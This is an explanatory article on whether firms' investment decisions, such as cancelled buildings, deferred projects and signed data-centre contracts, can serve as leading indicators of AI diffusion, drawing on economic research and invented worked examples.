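# Corporate investment decisions as leading indicators of AI diffusion

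## What investment decisions, AI diffusion and leading indicators are

An investment decision is a firm's choice to commit money now to something it expects to use for years, such as a warehouse, a machine, a room of servers or a large piece of software. Because these choices depend on expectations, investment plans can change well before output or employment does, and economists have long studied them for early signs of where an economy is going. Artificial intelligence (AI) is another reason to study them. If AI is changing how some kind of work gets done, firms that do that work, or own the buildings where people do it, have reason to change what they buy. Owners occasionally say that AI influenced their decision. For example, Mollman (2024) reported in *Fortune* that the film-maker Tyler Perry put an $800 million studio expansion on hold after seeing Sora, a video generator from the AI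 company OpenAI.

Most of the familiar evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Scores arrive quickly and are easy to compare, but they measure performance under test conditions, which differ from those in an office or a factory. Nobody can yet calculate whether firms' decisions to spend or not to spend show AI's real effects earlier and more reliably than benchmark scores do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of research on forecasting advanced AI, lists gaps in the field, including the lack of any model with validated parameters that connects technical capability to changes in society.

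### Capability, diffusion and impact

A capability is what an AI system can do when tested. For example, a system might read photographed receipts and enter the amount in the right account 98 times out of 100. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular use across firms and tasks. In this example, the system would have diffused if, two years later, most bookkeeping offices ran their receipts through one like it every week. Impact is a measurable change in output, cost, prices or employment caused by the use of AI. Here, using the system might lead those offices to charge a café less for its monthly accounts, or let them serve the same number of cafés with fewer staff hours.

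Progress can stall at either step. An office may not use a system that passes every test, because its clients' records are in old software that the system cannot access. Or every office may use the system while the price of bookkeeping stays the same, because staff spend the time they save checking the entries.

The first of these gaps is already large. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) simulated workers using a chatbot on the tasks that make up US occupations and estimated how much time each worker would save. They found that chatbots could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. But for 79% of the tasks with a substantial predicted saving, they found little use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Apart from the limits of chatbots themselves, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles to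 further savings were privacy rules and companies' closed internal systems. The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude is only one product and the savings are simulated, but it would take a large measurement error to explain the whole gap. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI agents' test results with real-world use in nine occupations.

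Benchmarks also cover the economy unevenly. Wan and colleagues cite a count in which topics like mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which merges many benchmarks into a single scale, warns that the underlying tests often lack realism and that scores depend on details of the test set-up that differ from how people use the products.

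The US Census Bureau publishes an official count of AI diffusion among businesses. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of businesses were using AI in the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026. The share was 39.7% in the information sector, around 14% in retail, and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. The Bureau counts a firm as a user if it used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The figure therefore measures how widely AI has spread, but not how much each firm uses it. A shop whose owner wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending department around AI.

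People disagree about how long AI capability will stay ahead of its use, and the answer affects which indicator to trust. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new methods, products built on them and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed, and that the large economic effects will take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They attribute the opposing view, that a sufficiently capable AI will overcome these obstacles, to many heads of AI companies. Spending data will add little if the company heads are right, because diffusion will closely follow high test scores. But if Kapoor and his colleagues are right, scores can rise for years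 while most firms carry on much as before, and a firm's own decisions then contain information that no test of the AI could supply.

### Capital spending, operating spending and changed plans

Accountants divide a firm's spending into capital spending (capex) and operating spending (opex). Capex buys assets that last for years, such as buildings, machines, servers and some software. The firm records the asset on its books and deducts part of its cost from profit each year, which is called depreciation. Opex covers running costs such as wages, subscriptions and payments for AI use, and the firm deducts it from profit immediately.

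Spending on AI can count as either capital spending or an expense. Suppose a chain of bookkeeping offices buys $2 million of servers to run its own AI models. That is capital spending. If it rents the same computing power by the month, it gets much the same service but its capital spending is zero. The Census Bureau's *Noncapitalized Expenditures* classifies operating leases, software licences and service agreements as expenses, along with purchases below the firm's own threshold for recording an asset. The Bureau's capital spending survey leaves out chatbot subscriptions because it covers only structures and equipment, including software that firms have recorded as an asset, as its *Information for Respondents* explains.

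A firm can evidently adopt AI on a large scale with little sign of it in capex, and its capex may even fall if it switches from its own servers to rented ones. The OECD's *An overview of prior research on the diffusion of artificial intelligence* describes a 2022 survey of British businesses in which firms that had adopted AI spent about 9% of their turnover on it, 73% of it on staff and 27% on technology. The survey predates the spread of chatbots, and the split has probably changed since.

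Press reports tend to blur the differences between cancelling, deferring and reallocating an investment. Suppose an insurer has announced a $60 million call centre. It cancels the project if it drops it, pays off the contractors and writes off the design work. It defers the project if it keeps the land and the drawings but moves the starting date. A project "on hold" counts as deferred even without a new date. The insurer reallocates the $60 million if it spends the money on something else, such as software that answers calls.

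A deferral costs the least to reverse, so it is the weakest evidence of a changed view. Firms postpone buildings whenever borrowing becomes expensive or the outlook uncertain. A cancellation is stronger evidence because the insurer loses money if it changes its mind again. A decision that costs money to reverse is a commitment, unlike a statement or a plan, and both investing and withdrawing can be commitments. Reallocation is the most useful for tracing AI, since the new purchase helps explain why the insurer gave up the old one. It is also the easiest to miss, because the insurer's total capital budget may not change. If the new software comes as a subscription, the capital budget shrinks by $60 million and the reallocation looks like a cut.

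### Builders, users and exposed firms

A $100 million cut to a firm's capital budget means different things depending on whether the firm is a builder, a user or an exposed firm. Builders, such as cloud companies putting up data centres, create AI capacity. Users apply AI in their work. Exposed firms, such as a landlord whose tenants run call centres, own assets that AI might make less valuable.

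| Who cuts $100 million | What it drops | If AI use is growing | If it is not, or AI is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder (cloud company) | A data centre | Better chips do the same work in less space | Customers are buying less AI than the company expected |
| User (insurer) | Servers of its own | It now rents AI by the month | Its AI trial failed and it has stopped |
| Exposed firm (landlord) | A call-centre building | Tenants expect AI to answer their calls | Interest rates rose, or the tenants are moving abroad |

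Without further investigation, the natural explanation for the builder's cut is that demand for AI is disappointing. If AI explains the landlord's cut, however, that cut is a sign that AI is spreading, because call center buildings lose value as it does. The insurer's cut is nearly uninformative until someone looks at its operating spending. Adding the cuts together gives a $300 million fall in investment, but this total mixes possible evidence against diffusion with possible evidence for it.

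Large companies can belong to more than one group. A retailer may rent out computing power, use AI to plan its deliveries and own thousands of checkouts that AI could replace. Classifying each investment decision by its intended asset is therefore safer than classifying the company.

### How to score a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that tends to move before the outcome it is used to predict. The Conference Board (2022), a business research group that publishes an index of leading indicators, traces the approach to economists at the US National Bureau of Economic Research in the mid-1930s. They looked for statistics that changed direction before the business cycle did, and distinguished them from coincident indicators, such as employment and production, which move with the cycle.

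Scoring an indicator requires a rule for when it has given a signal. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart track several economic series and treat a series crossing a set threshold as a signal that a crisis may come within the next 24 months. Lower thresholds miss fewer crises but give more false signals, so they choose thresholds that balance the two kinds of error. An investment signal needs a similar rule, for example that at least three large firms in an industry have cancelled projects worth more than a given sum within a year.

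The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst takes 40 technologies, of which 10 spread within five years and 30 did not. The investment signal had appeared for 7 of the 10 before they spread, and for 6 of the 30 that did not spread.

| | Spread within five years | Did not spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appeared | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| No signal | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

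The hit rate is the share of cases with the outcome in which the signal appeared beforehand, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the outcome in which the signal appeared, here 6 out of 30, or 20%. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 70 / 20 = 3.5, which means the signal was 3.5 times as common among technologies that spread as among those that did not.

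The signals identified 70% of the technologies that spread (the hit rate), but only 7 of the 13 signals, or 54%, were right. Technologies that failed to spread outnumbered those that spread by three to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced nearly as many wrong signals as right ones.

The likelihood ratio measures how far a signal should move a forecast, and it is easiest to apply using odds. Before any signal, the odds that a technology from this list would spread were 10 to 30, or 1 to 3. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 3, which is the same 54%. In a field where only one technology in 20 spreads that fast, the starting odds are 1 to 19. The same signal raises them to 3.5 to 19, a chance of about 16%, so the forecast should still be that the technology will probably not spread in time. The absence of a signal is also some evidence that a technology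 won't spread. Only 3 of the 27 technologies without a signal did, or 11%, compared with 25% of the whole list.

With only forty cases, a single judgment can noticeably change the likelihood ratio. It would be 4.2 if the analyst had counted five false alarms instead of six, and 3.0 if the analyst had counted seven. Real collections of investment decisions are often smaller, so their ratios should be treated as at least this uncertain.

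The table omits lead time, the time between the signal and the outcome. The Conference Board (2024) says its US index leads turning points in the economy by around seven months on average, but the actual lead has varied greatly from one turn to the next, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*. Slow publication also reduces how much warning a signal gives. The Census Bureau starts collecting its annual capital spending figures about three months after the year ends and continues for nine months, so the last forms can arrive almost two years after a firm spent money in January. Readers of official statistics may therefore get no warning from a signal that leads diffusion by two years.

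### Earlier and more reliable are separate claims

Leading indicators, which move before the economy does, can be less reliable than coincident indicators, which move with it. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, reports scores from 0 to 100 for two qualities related to reliability, using US economic series from 1947 to 1980. Leading series averaged 68 and coincident series 77 for how regularly their movements matched the business cycle, with points deducted for extra movements that could give false signals. For smoothness, meaning freedom from erratic jumps, they averaged 57 and 87. Zarnowitz notes that averaging a series over several months removes some of the noise, but the average responds later and may lose part of its lead.

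Benchmarks and investment signals may well differ in the same way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call capability thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for real-world impact. In the invented example, that might mean a benchmark signal for all 10 technologies that spread and for 24 of the 30 that did not. The hit rate would be 100%, the false-alarm rate 80%, and the likelihood ratio 1.25. Such a signal barely improves a forecast, because only 10 of its 34 appearances (29%) would be right, compared with 25% for picking from the list at random. The benchmark signal might still come years before the investment signal. When a firm scraps a building because it has seen an AI system at work, the capability was visible before the investment decision. Investment comes first only when firms act on what they expect AI to do later, as builders of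 data centres must.

Investment could be a more reliable signal of AI diffusion without being an earlier one, or the reverse. Someone deciding whether to retrain staff might prefer an early but noisy signal, because training takes time and a false alarm does little harm. Someone about to sell a factory would want a more reliable signal, even if it came later.

An easier alternative to both is to ask firms what they intend to do. The Census Bureau asks whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, reports that around 9% of firms had such plans at the start of 2025 and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, found that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while growth in current use sped up only about six months later.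 One correctly anticipated acceleration is weak evidence that firms' plans predict their use of AI. But an investment signal takes far more work to collect than a survey answer, so it is worth collecting only if it gives more than six months' warning or is more accurate than the firms' own plans.

### Fixing the outcome and the window first

These scores are meaningful only if the analyst defines the outcome and its deadline before looking at the cases. Otherwise, the analyst can choose whichever definition gives the preferred result. The definition of AI use alone can determine whether a forecast was right. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and in September 10% said yes. In November it began asking about any business function, and Goldschlag reports that the figure was 17.3%. A forecast that at least 15% of firms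 would use AI by the end of the year would have looked wrong on the September question and right on the November one.

Whether an indicator counts as correct depends just as much on the time window. Goldschlag notes that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. As a signal of diffusion, early spending on motors would count as a false alarm with a five-year window and as a hit with a fifty-year one. Without a window, no signal would count as a false alarm, because an analyst could always say that the technology needs more time to spread.

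In December 2022, Ozyildirim (2022) reported in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* that the Conference Board's index was signalling a recession, which the Board expected to begin around the end of that year or early in 2023. The US economy kept growing. Because this forecast gave a date, anyone could count it as a false alarm without arguing about what it had meant.

The list of cases needs the same discipline. People remember the cancelled project that turned out to be an early sign of what followed, and an analyst who starts from famous technologies that spread can calculate a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. In the invented example, the result depended mostly on the 30 technologies that did not spread. Records of such technologies are also the hardest to find, because few people write about machines that did not sell.

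## What a firm's investment decision reveals about its expectations

An insurer deciding whether to build a $60 million call centre has to forecast how many customers will phone in ten years and whether people or AI will answer. Outsiders cannot see this forecast, but can infer something about it from whether the insurer builds. The decision counts as evidence because managers know their own business, the firm loses money if they are wrong, and it cannot recover much of what it has spent. An executive who predicts at a conference that AI will replace call centres does not put that money at risk.

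A firm's investment decisions reveal its expectations to some degree, but managers misjudge the future, copy each other and sometimes spend for reasons that have little to do with the firm's prospects. Firms also often postpone projects they expect to be profitable when they could not recover the money once spent.

### What managers know and where they go wrong

Finance chiefs seem to know things that share prices don't reflect. In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2015) used a quarterly Duke University survey that asks finance chiefs of US companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. When finance chiefs expected earnings to grow one percentage point faster, they planned to raise capital spending by about 0.6 points more. Within individual firms, the figure was about 0.4 points. The relationship held after controlling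 for share prices, borrowing costs and past cash flow.

The same survey shows that finance chiefs were regularly too optimistic after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. When the past year's earnings were higher by one percentage point of assets, earnings growth over the next year slowed by about 12 points on average, but finance chiefs expected it to slow by only about 3. The direction of their errors could therefore be predicted from the past year's earnings. Stock-market analysts made the same mistake. If several insurers drop their building plans after a poor year, they may be reacting to the poor year rather than to AI.

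Managers also know much more about their own business than about AI. The insurer knows how many calls it gets, what they are about and what its staff cost. If it has tried an AI system on those calls, it knows how often the system failed. But the insurer has no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in three years, so its decision is better evidence of how well today's systems do its work than of the pace of AI progress.

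### Copying, rivalry and empire building

If ten insurers cancel call centres, nine of them may be following the first. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys economic models of when firms take up new technology. In some of these models, every firm prefers to let another go first, because the first adopter's experience shows the rest how well the technology works. Following is sensible for the firms, but the later decisions contain less new information than the first. Firms can also follow each other into a mistake, as telecoms companies did around 2000 when they laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed.

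Counting copied decisions as independent can badly distort a forecast. Suppose each cancellation has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and the starting odds that AI will spread through the industry are 1 to 3. Three independent cancellations multiply the odds by 3.5 three times, which raises the chance from 25% to about 93%. If two of the firms copied the third and had no additional information, the chance is only 54%.

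Rivalry can have a similar effect, because a firm may buy a technology early to stop a competitor from getting ahead, even if it would have preferred to wait. Hoppe cites a study of US daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967, which found that where one of two papers in a market had closed, the survivor was less likely than other papers to adopt the new offset printing presses. Some of the papers that did buy presses were presumably worried about a local rival as well as impressed by the technology.

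Executives may also spend because they like to run a larger company, which economists call empire building. Titman, Wei and Xie (2003), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, found that firms that substantially increased their capital investment later earned shareholders below-benchmark returns. The effect was stronger at firms with high cash flow and little debt, where executives have more freedom to spend, and was significant only when hostile takeovers were less common. Low returns could also follow heavy investment because firms invest more when investors are content with lower returns. That would not obviously explain why the threat of a takeover matters, so empire building probably accounts for some of the effect. If executives lean towards spending, a cut is better evidence of what they believe than an increase of the same size.

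### The value of waiting

Spending that a firm cannot recover makes its decision more credible, but it also gives the firm a reason to delay. Suppose an insurer can build a call centre for 100. Once built, the centre is worth 150, or nothing if AI takes over the calls. The insurer will know which in a year. It can build now, or wait and build only if the centre will be useful. Its discount rate is 10%, so 110 next year is worth 100 today.

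Say the insurer puts the chance that AI will make the building obsolete at 30%. Building now gives it a 70% chance of an asset worth 150, at a certain cost of 100:

0.7 × 150 − 100 = 5

If it waits, there is a 70% chance that it will build next year and gain 50, and a 30% chance that it will spend nothing. Discounted by a year, that is worth:

0.7 × (150 − 100) / 1.10 = 31.8

Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth about six times as much. A gain of 50 next year is worth only 45.5 today, but by waiting the insurer avoids losing 100 in the 30% of cases where AI takes over.

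| Chance that AI makes the building worthless | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 45.5 |
| 4% | 44 | 43.6 |
| 5% | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| 10% | 35 | 40.9 |
| 30% | 5 | 31.8 |
| 50% | −25 | 22.7 |

The two choices are equally good when the chance of obsolescence is about 4.3%, and above that the insurer should wait. The net-present-value rule, the usual test of an investment, compares what the asset is worth on average with what it costs. By that rule, the insurer would build whenever the chance was below 33%. Hoppe describes models of technology adoption in which a firm that can wait should likewise require more from an investment than the net-present-value rule does.

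In this example, an outsider who sees the insurer defer the building can therefore conclude only that its managers put the chance of AI answering the calls above about 4%. They could be right to wait even if they thought AI would almost certainly fail, so deferring is weak evidence that they expect AI to take over. Going ahead with the building is strong evidence that they don't, because managers who understood the value of waiting would build only if they put the chance below about 4%.

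Cancelling is different if keeping the project open costs money. Suppose the insurer must pay 10 now to keep the site and permits for another year. It should then build if the chance of obsolescence is below about 14%, pay to wait if it is between 14% and 78%, and give up the project if it is above 78%. Hoppe reports a comparable result for firms deciding whether to adopt a technology when information costs money. A firm adopts if it is confident enough, drops the idea if doubtful enough, and keeps investigating in between. Cancelling a project that was cheap to keep open is therefore much better evidence of a changed view than postponing it.

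The 4% figure depends on the assumptions. If the insurer could sell an obsolete building for 60 in today's money, it should wait only when the chance is above about 10%. If it could get back the full 100, it should never wait. If a year's delay let a rival take customers and reduced the building's value from 150 to 140, the break-even chance would be 12%. If the insurer had to wait five years for the answer instead of one, the break-even chance would be about 16%. These break-even chances are all far below 50%, so the main conclusion still holds for buildings that are hard to sell or put to another use. It matters less for a building such as a standard office in a busy city, which another tenant could take over.

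Firms may not follow this logic closely. In economy-wide data, Gennaioli and colleagues found that share-price volatility and a measure of economic policy uncertainty explained little of planned investment after controlling for expected earnings. If firms gave much weight to the benefits of waiting, uncertainty would probably matter more. However, these measures are very general and would barely reflect doubts about the future of call centres. The example suggests how little belief in AI a deferral requires, but it does not show that firms actually defer at 5%.

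### Waiting for better technology

The insurer may also put off buying the AI. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On technological expectations* (1976) that a firm's decision to adopt a new technology depends heavily on how it expects the technology to develop. A purchase that looks profitable today can be a mistake if a much better version is about to appear, so a delay that seems irrational to an outsider may be reasonable.

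Suppose software that answers the insurer's calls costs $10 million and saves $4 million a year. Over five years, ignoring interest, the insurer gains $10 million by buying now and $6 million by buying a year later, so it should buy now. But suppose it learns that next year's version will cost the same and save $8 million a year.

| What the insurer does | Cost | Savings over five years | Net gain |
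|---|---|---|---|
| Buys today's version and keeps it | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Buys today's version and replaces it next year | $20 million | $36 million | $16 million |
| Waits and buys next year's version | $10 million | $32 million | $22 million |

The insurer does best to buy nothing this year. Its spending has fallen to zero even though today's software is as good as it was before the news and the insurer has become more optimistic about AI.

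Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, developed a general model of this choice, in which the firm knows what the current technology is worth but not when a better one will arrive. According to Hoppe's summary, the announcement of a discovery can delay the adoption of technology already on sale. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, added uncertainty about how large the improvement will be and tested the idea on makers of printed circuit boards who were deciding whether to adopt a new way of mounting components. He found that uncertainty about technological progress discouraged them from adopting the version then available. Manufacturers with more skill and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early.

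Such delays can be long. Hoppe gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. No major US steel producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2% of US steel capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. Ulrich Doraszelski, whose work she reviews, suggests that steelmakers may have been waiting for the furnace to become good enough.

Fast progress in AI could therefore hold back spending on it for a time, so low spending by users may be a sign that they expect better systems soon, rather than that AI is disappointing them. Subscriptions weaken this effect, since a firm that pays by the month can switch when a better model comes out. But it still has to connect the system to its records and retrain its staff, and it may put off that work if it expects to redo it in a year. If the insurer expects AI to improve quickly, it might even defer both the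 call centre and the software that would replace it. Its capital spending would then look the same as that of a firm with no interest in AI and no money to invest.

### How well plans predict spending

An investment plan is a useful signal only if the firm usually carries it out. Economists have been checking this since the 1940s. *Plant and Equipment Programs and their Realization* (Friend and Bronfenbrenner, 1955) used a US government survey in which about 2,000 firms reported early each year how much they expected to spend on buildings and equipment. *Capital Expenditures Forecasts by Individual Firms* (Levine, 1960) extended the comparison of planned and actual spending to 1954 and compared the results with those of a Canadian survey taken each December. The table shows the percentage by which actual spending exceeded or fell short of the firms' total forecast.

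| Year | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | +16% | −3% |
| 1948 | +3% | +4% |
| 1949 | −1% | +2% |
| 1950 | +15% | +5% |
| 1951 | −2% | +7% |
| 1952 | +1% | +2% |
| 1953 | +5% | +4% |
| 1954 | −2% | −8% |

The US totals were within 5% of actual spending in six of the eight years. One of the two large misses was in 1950, when the Korean War began after firms had answered the survey. US firms also correctly forecast the fall in spending in 1949, which is harder than predicting another year of growth. In the Canadian survey, firms forecast an increase for 1954, but spending fell.

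Individual firms' plans were far less accurate than the totals. Friend and Bronfenbrenner compared planned and actual spending in 1949 for 941 manufacturers, and a little over a quarter came within 20% of their plans. More than a fifth spent over twice what they had planned, and about a tenth spent less than half. The totals were accurate because these errors largely cancelled out and large firms planned better. Among firms with assets above $50 million, 48% came within 20% of their plans, compared with 22% of those with assets below $10 million. Levine warned that errors that had cancelled out for a decade might not always do so, since a single cause could push many firms in the same direction.

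AI might be such a cause. Even if it is not, these figures are a reason to distrust signals based on one or two firms, especially small ones, because their plans often change anyway. Friend and Bronfenbrenner also reported why plans changed, using a questionnaire sent to firms whose 1949 spending had differed greatly from their forecasts. A worse outlook for sales or earnings accounted for nearly half of the cases in which firms spent less than planned. The availability of outside finance hardly mattered, and technological developments mattered only moderately more. The 1949 downturn was mild and ordinary, and a period of rapid technical change might look different. But a new technology should not be the default explanation when a firm cuts its plans.

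Later studies confirm that firms' plans help predict total investment. Lamont (1999), in *Investment Plans and Stock Returns*, found that the plans US firms reported at the beginning of the year explained more than three quarters of the variation in the growth of total real investment between 1948 and 1993. Total departures from these plans during the year were correlated with changes in profits but almost uncorrelated with share prices that year. In the Duke survey, Gennaioli and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between planned and actual investment growth for the economy as a whole, which means that plans explained about 61% of the variation. This is lower than Lamont's figure, but the period and the survey differ.

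Investment plans also contain more than a forecast of profits. *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation* (Charoenwong, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) followed around 6,000 Japanese firms a year from 2005 to 2016, covering about 60% of the country's employment. Spending plans helped predict actual spending even after accounting for expected profits and surprises during the year. Firms that strayed further from their plans were less profitable the following year. Some of these firms may have had problems that the data did not capture, but the result fits the idea that a budget is a partial commitment that firms are reluctant to abandon.

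Surveys like these keep individual answers confidential, so an outsider who wants to follow particular firms needs another source. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023) used earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives discuss results with investors. They split 74,429 transcripts from 2006 to 2020 into parts of under 2,500 words and asked ChatGPT, for each part, how the firm planned to change its capital spending over the next year. Each part received a score from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase, or 0 if it gave no information. The firm's score for that quarter was the average over the parts. It measures what executives say about their spending rather than how often they mention AI.

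Higher scores predicted higher capital spending for up to nine quarters, after controlling for current spending, cash flow and the firm's stock-market value relative to its capital. The effect was modest, at about 5% of the average firm's capital spending. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with extra spending of 0.51% of the firm's assets over the nine quarters, while the average firm spent 1.15% of its assets per quarter, or just over 10% in total.

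Jha and colleagues also compared the scores with the Duke survey in the 1,338 cases where they had both. Firms with scores below −0.2 expected to cut capital spending by 8.9% on average, while those above 0.2 expected to raise it by 11.2%. The scores can therefore separate groups of firms reasonably well, but they explained only 1.4% of the variation in individual answers, which makes them a poor guide to what any one firm will do.

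The language model's output might have reflected training data about what later happened to these companies. To check, the researchers repeated the test on calls from late 2021 and 2022, after the model's training data ended, and on transcripts with names and dates removed. The main results held in both tests.

### The record of the Leading Economic Index

Economists have far more practice predicting recessions than the spread of AI, but their best-known US index, the Conference Board's Leading Economic Index, has recently predicted recessions poorly. It combines ten series, two of which directly concern investment: orders for capital goods (excluding defence and aircraft) and permits for new housing. The others include share prices, claims for unemployment insurance and consumers' expectations.

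According to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Edged Up in July* (2026), the index signals a recession when it falls over six months at an annual rate of more than 4.3% and weakness is widespread among its components. The false signal that began in 2022 lasted into 2024. The index gave another signal in the late summer of 2025, according to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in March After Increasing* (2026). Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that the economy was still growing a year later, with output rising at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026. By July 2026 the index was slightly higher than in January, its first six-month gain since before the 2022 signal.

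The two false alarms show that a rule fitted to past recessions can stop working, though they are too few to make the index worthless. One possible reason is that the economy has changed. At the end of 2025 the main drags on the index were consumer expectations and new orders, according to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Continued to Decline in December*. By August 2026 the Board expected business investment in AI to drive growth. If AI spending kept the economy growing despite gloomy consumers and weak manufacturing orders, the index gave those two measures too much weight. An index of AI investment signals would have much less history behind it, and the way firms buy AI is changing even faster than the economy.

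### From spending to adoption

The research on investment plans tests whether firms spend what they said they would. Whether that spending helps predict the spread of a technology is a separate question, because plans can be accurate forecasts of spending but poor forecasts of adoption. Suppose 100 firms plan to buy AI servers, 90 of them do, and 36 of those 90 are using the servers regularly two years later. The plans were 90% accurate as forecasts of spending and 36% as forecasts of adoption.

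For exposed firms, it is possible to predict investment without knowing whether AI will do the work. When the insurer cancels its call centre, anyone can predict with near certainty that it will not spend the $60 million there. That prediction will come true whether AI answers the calls, the insurer moves the work abroad, or its customers start using a website.

Even if a firm's plan for next year is accurate, it may cover only a small part of the time a technology takes to spread. The surveys cover the next quarter or the next 12 months, and the earnings-call scores predict spending for a little over two years. The oxygen furnace took 31 years from its development to reach 80% of US steel capacity.

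To find out whether investment predicts adoption, an analyst has to track the same decisions for longer and record a second outcome for each. For the call centres, that outcome might be the share of an insurer's calls that AI answers without human help three years after the decision. The analyst would also need this figure for insurers that built their centres, because AI may be answering just as many of their calls.

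## Finding the data and telling commitments from talk

Much of what firms publish about investment consists of remarks, plans and applications that they can drop with little loss. An analyst who wants to follow investment decisions through to adoption first has to find them among this material. A practical way to do this is to sort the material by what the firm would lose by backing out.

### Ranking evidence by the cost of reversal

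The insurer's $60 million call centre, again with invented figures, shows how the loss from backing out depends on what the company has already done. An executive who says the company will need more space for its phone staff can take that back at no cost. Withdrawing a published plan may cause some embarrassment. If the insurer has paid $300,000 for an option to buy a site, it loses that sum by walking away, and a building contract with a 10% exit fee raises the loss to $6 million. If the insurer has already spent $40 million on a half-finished building that would sell for $15 million, it loses $25 million by giving up.

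The same ranking works for withdrawals, so a $6 million payment to get out of the contract ranks above a remark that the insurer may not need the building.

| Evidence | Public source | How late it arrives | Whom it covers | How it changes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remark | Earnings calls | Weeks after the quarter ends | Listed companies | The executive says something else next quarter |
| A published plan | Annual reports, investor presentations, utilities' demand forecasts | Weeks to months | Listed companies and regulated utilities | A new plan replaces the old one, often without explanation |
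| A permit or land option | Planning records and land registries | Days to weeks, though some options never appear | Anyone who builds, one local authority at a time | Permits and options expire without an announcement |
| A contract with exit fees | Purchase-commitment notes in company filings, utility agreements | Up to about three months after the year ends for annual reports, irregular for utilities | Mostly large listed companies and large power users | Totals move as firms sign, complete or drop contracts |
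| Money spent | Company accounts, official capital spending surveys | Weeks for accounts, a year or more for surveys | Listed companies for accounts, nearly all kinds of business for surveys | Companies occasionally restate accounts, and statisticians revise survey totals |

The strongest evidence tends to become available last. Contracts are often the best compromise between strong evidence and early evidence, because firms may sign them years before the asset is in use.

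Each source also has gaps. A purchase-commitment note lists what a company has contracted to buy in later years, and investors closely follow those of the large cloud companies. But these notes usually give only totals, so a reader cannot see which contract a firm has dropped, and they may leave out contracts that are cheap to cancel. Planning records describe individual buildings, but the applicant may be a landlord who does not name the tenant. Official surveys include private companies but publish only totals. Surveys of AI budgets, like published plans, record intentions rather than commitments.

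The amount at stake matters as much as the type of evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that the utility PPL defended its demand forecast by saying that the developers of the data centres it counted had signed contracts with financial commitments, often of tens of millions of dollars. But a large data centre can cost billions, so a developer who came to doubt the project might well pay to leave.

### AEP Ohio's data-centre queue

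In Ohio, outsiders can follow a group of projects from enquiry to contract. AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because the transmission lines into the area had no room left. Enquiries kept coming, and *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?* (Tomich, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2025, 50 customers were asking the utility for a total of 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly three times New York City's peak demand. AEP Ohio's existing customers together peak at between 8 and 10.5 GW.

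AEP Ohio asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, in May 2024 for a separate tariff, or published set of prices and conditions, for data centres. According to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*, the utility wanted developers to pay for 90 to 95% of their projected demand for ten years, whether or not they used it. The regulator approved a milder version in July 2025, and the queue then shrank in two steps.

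| Stage | What the developer had to do | Capacity | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Ask AEP Ohio for power | About 30 GW | |
| Study request | Control a site, specify the project and pay a fee | 13.0 GW | 43% |
| Signed contract | Accept long-term minimum charges and, in most cases, post collateral | 5.6 GW | 43% |

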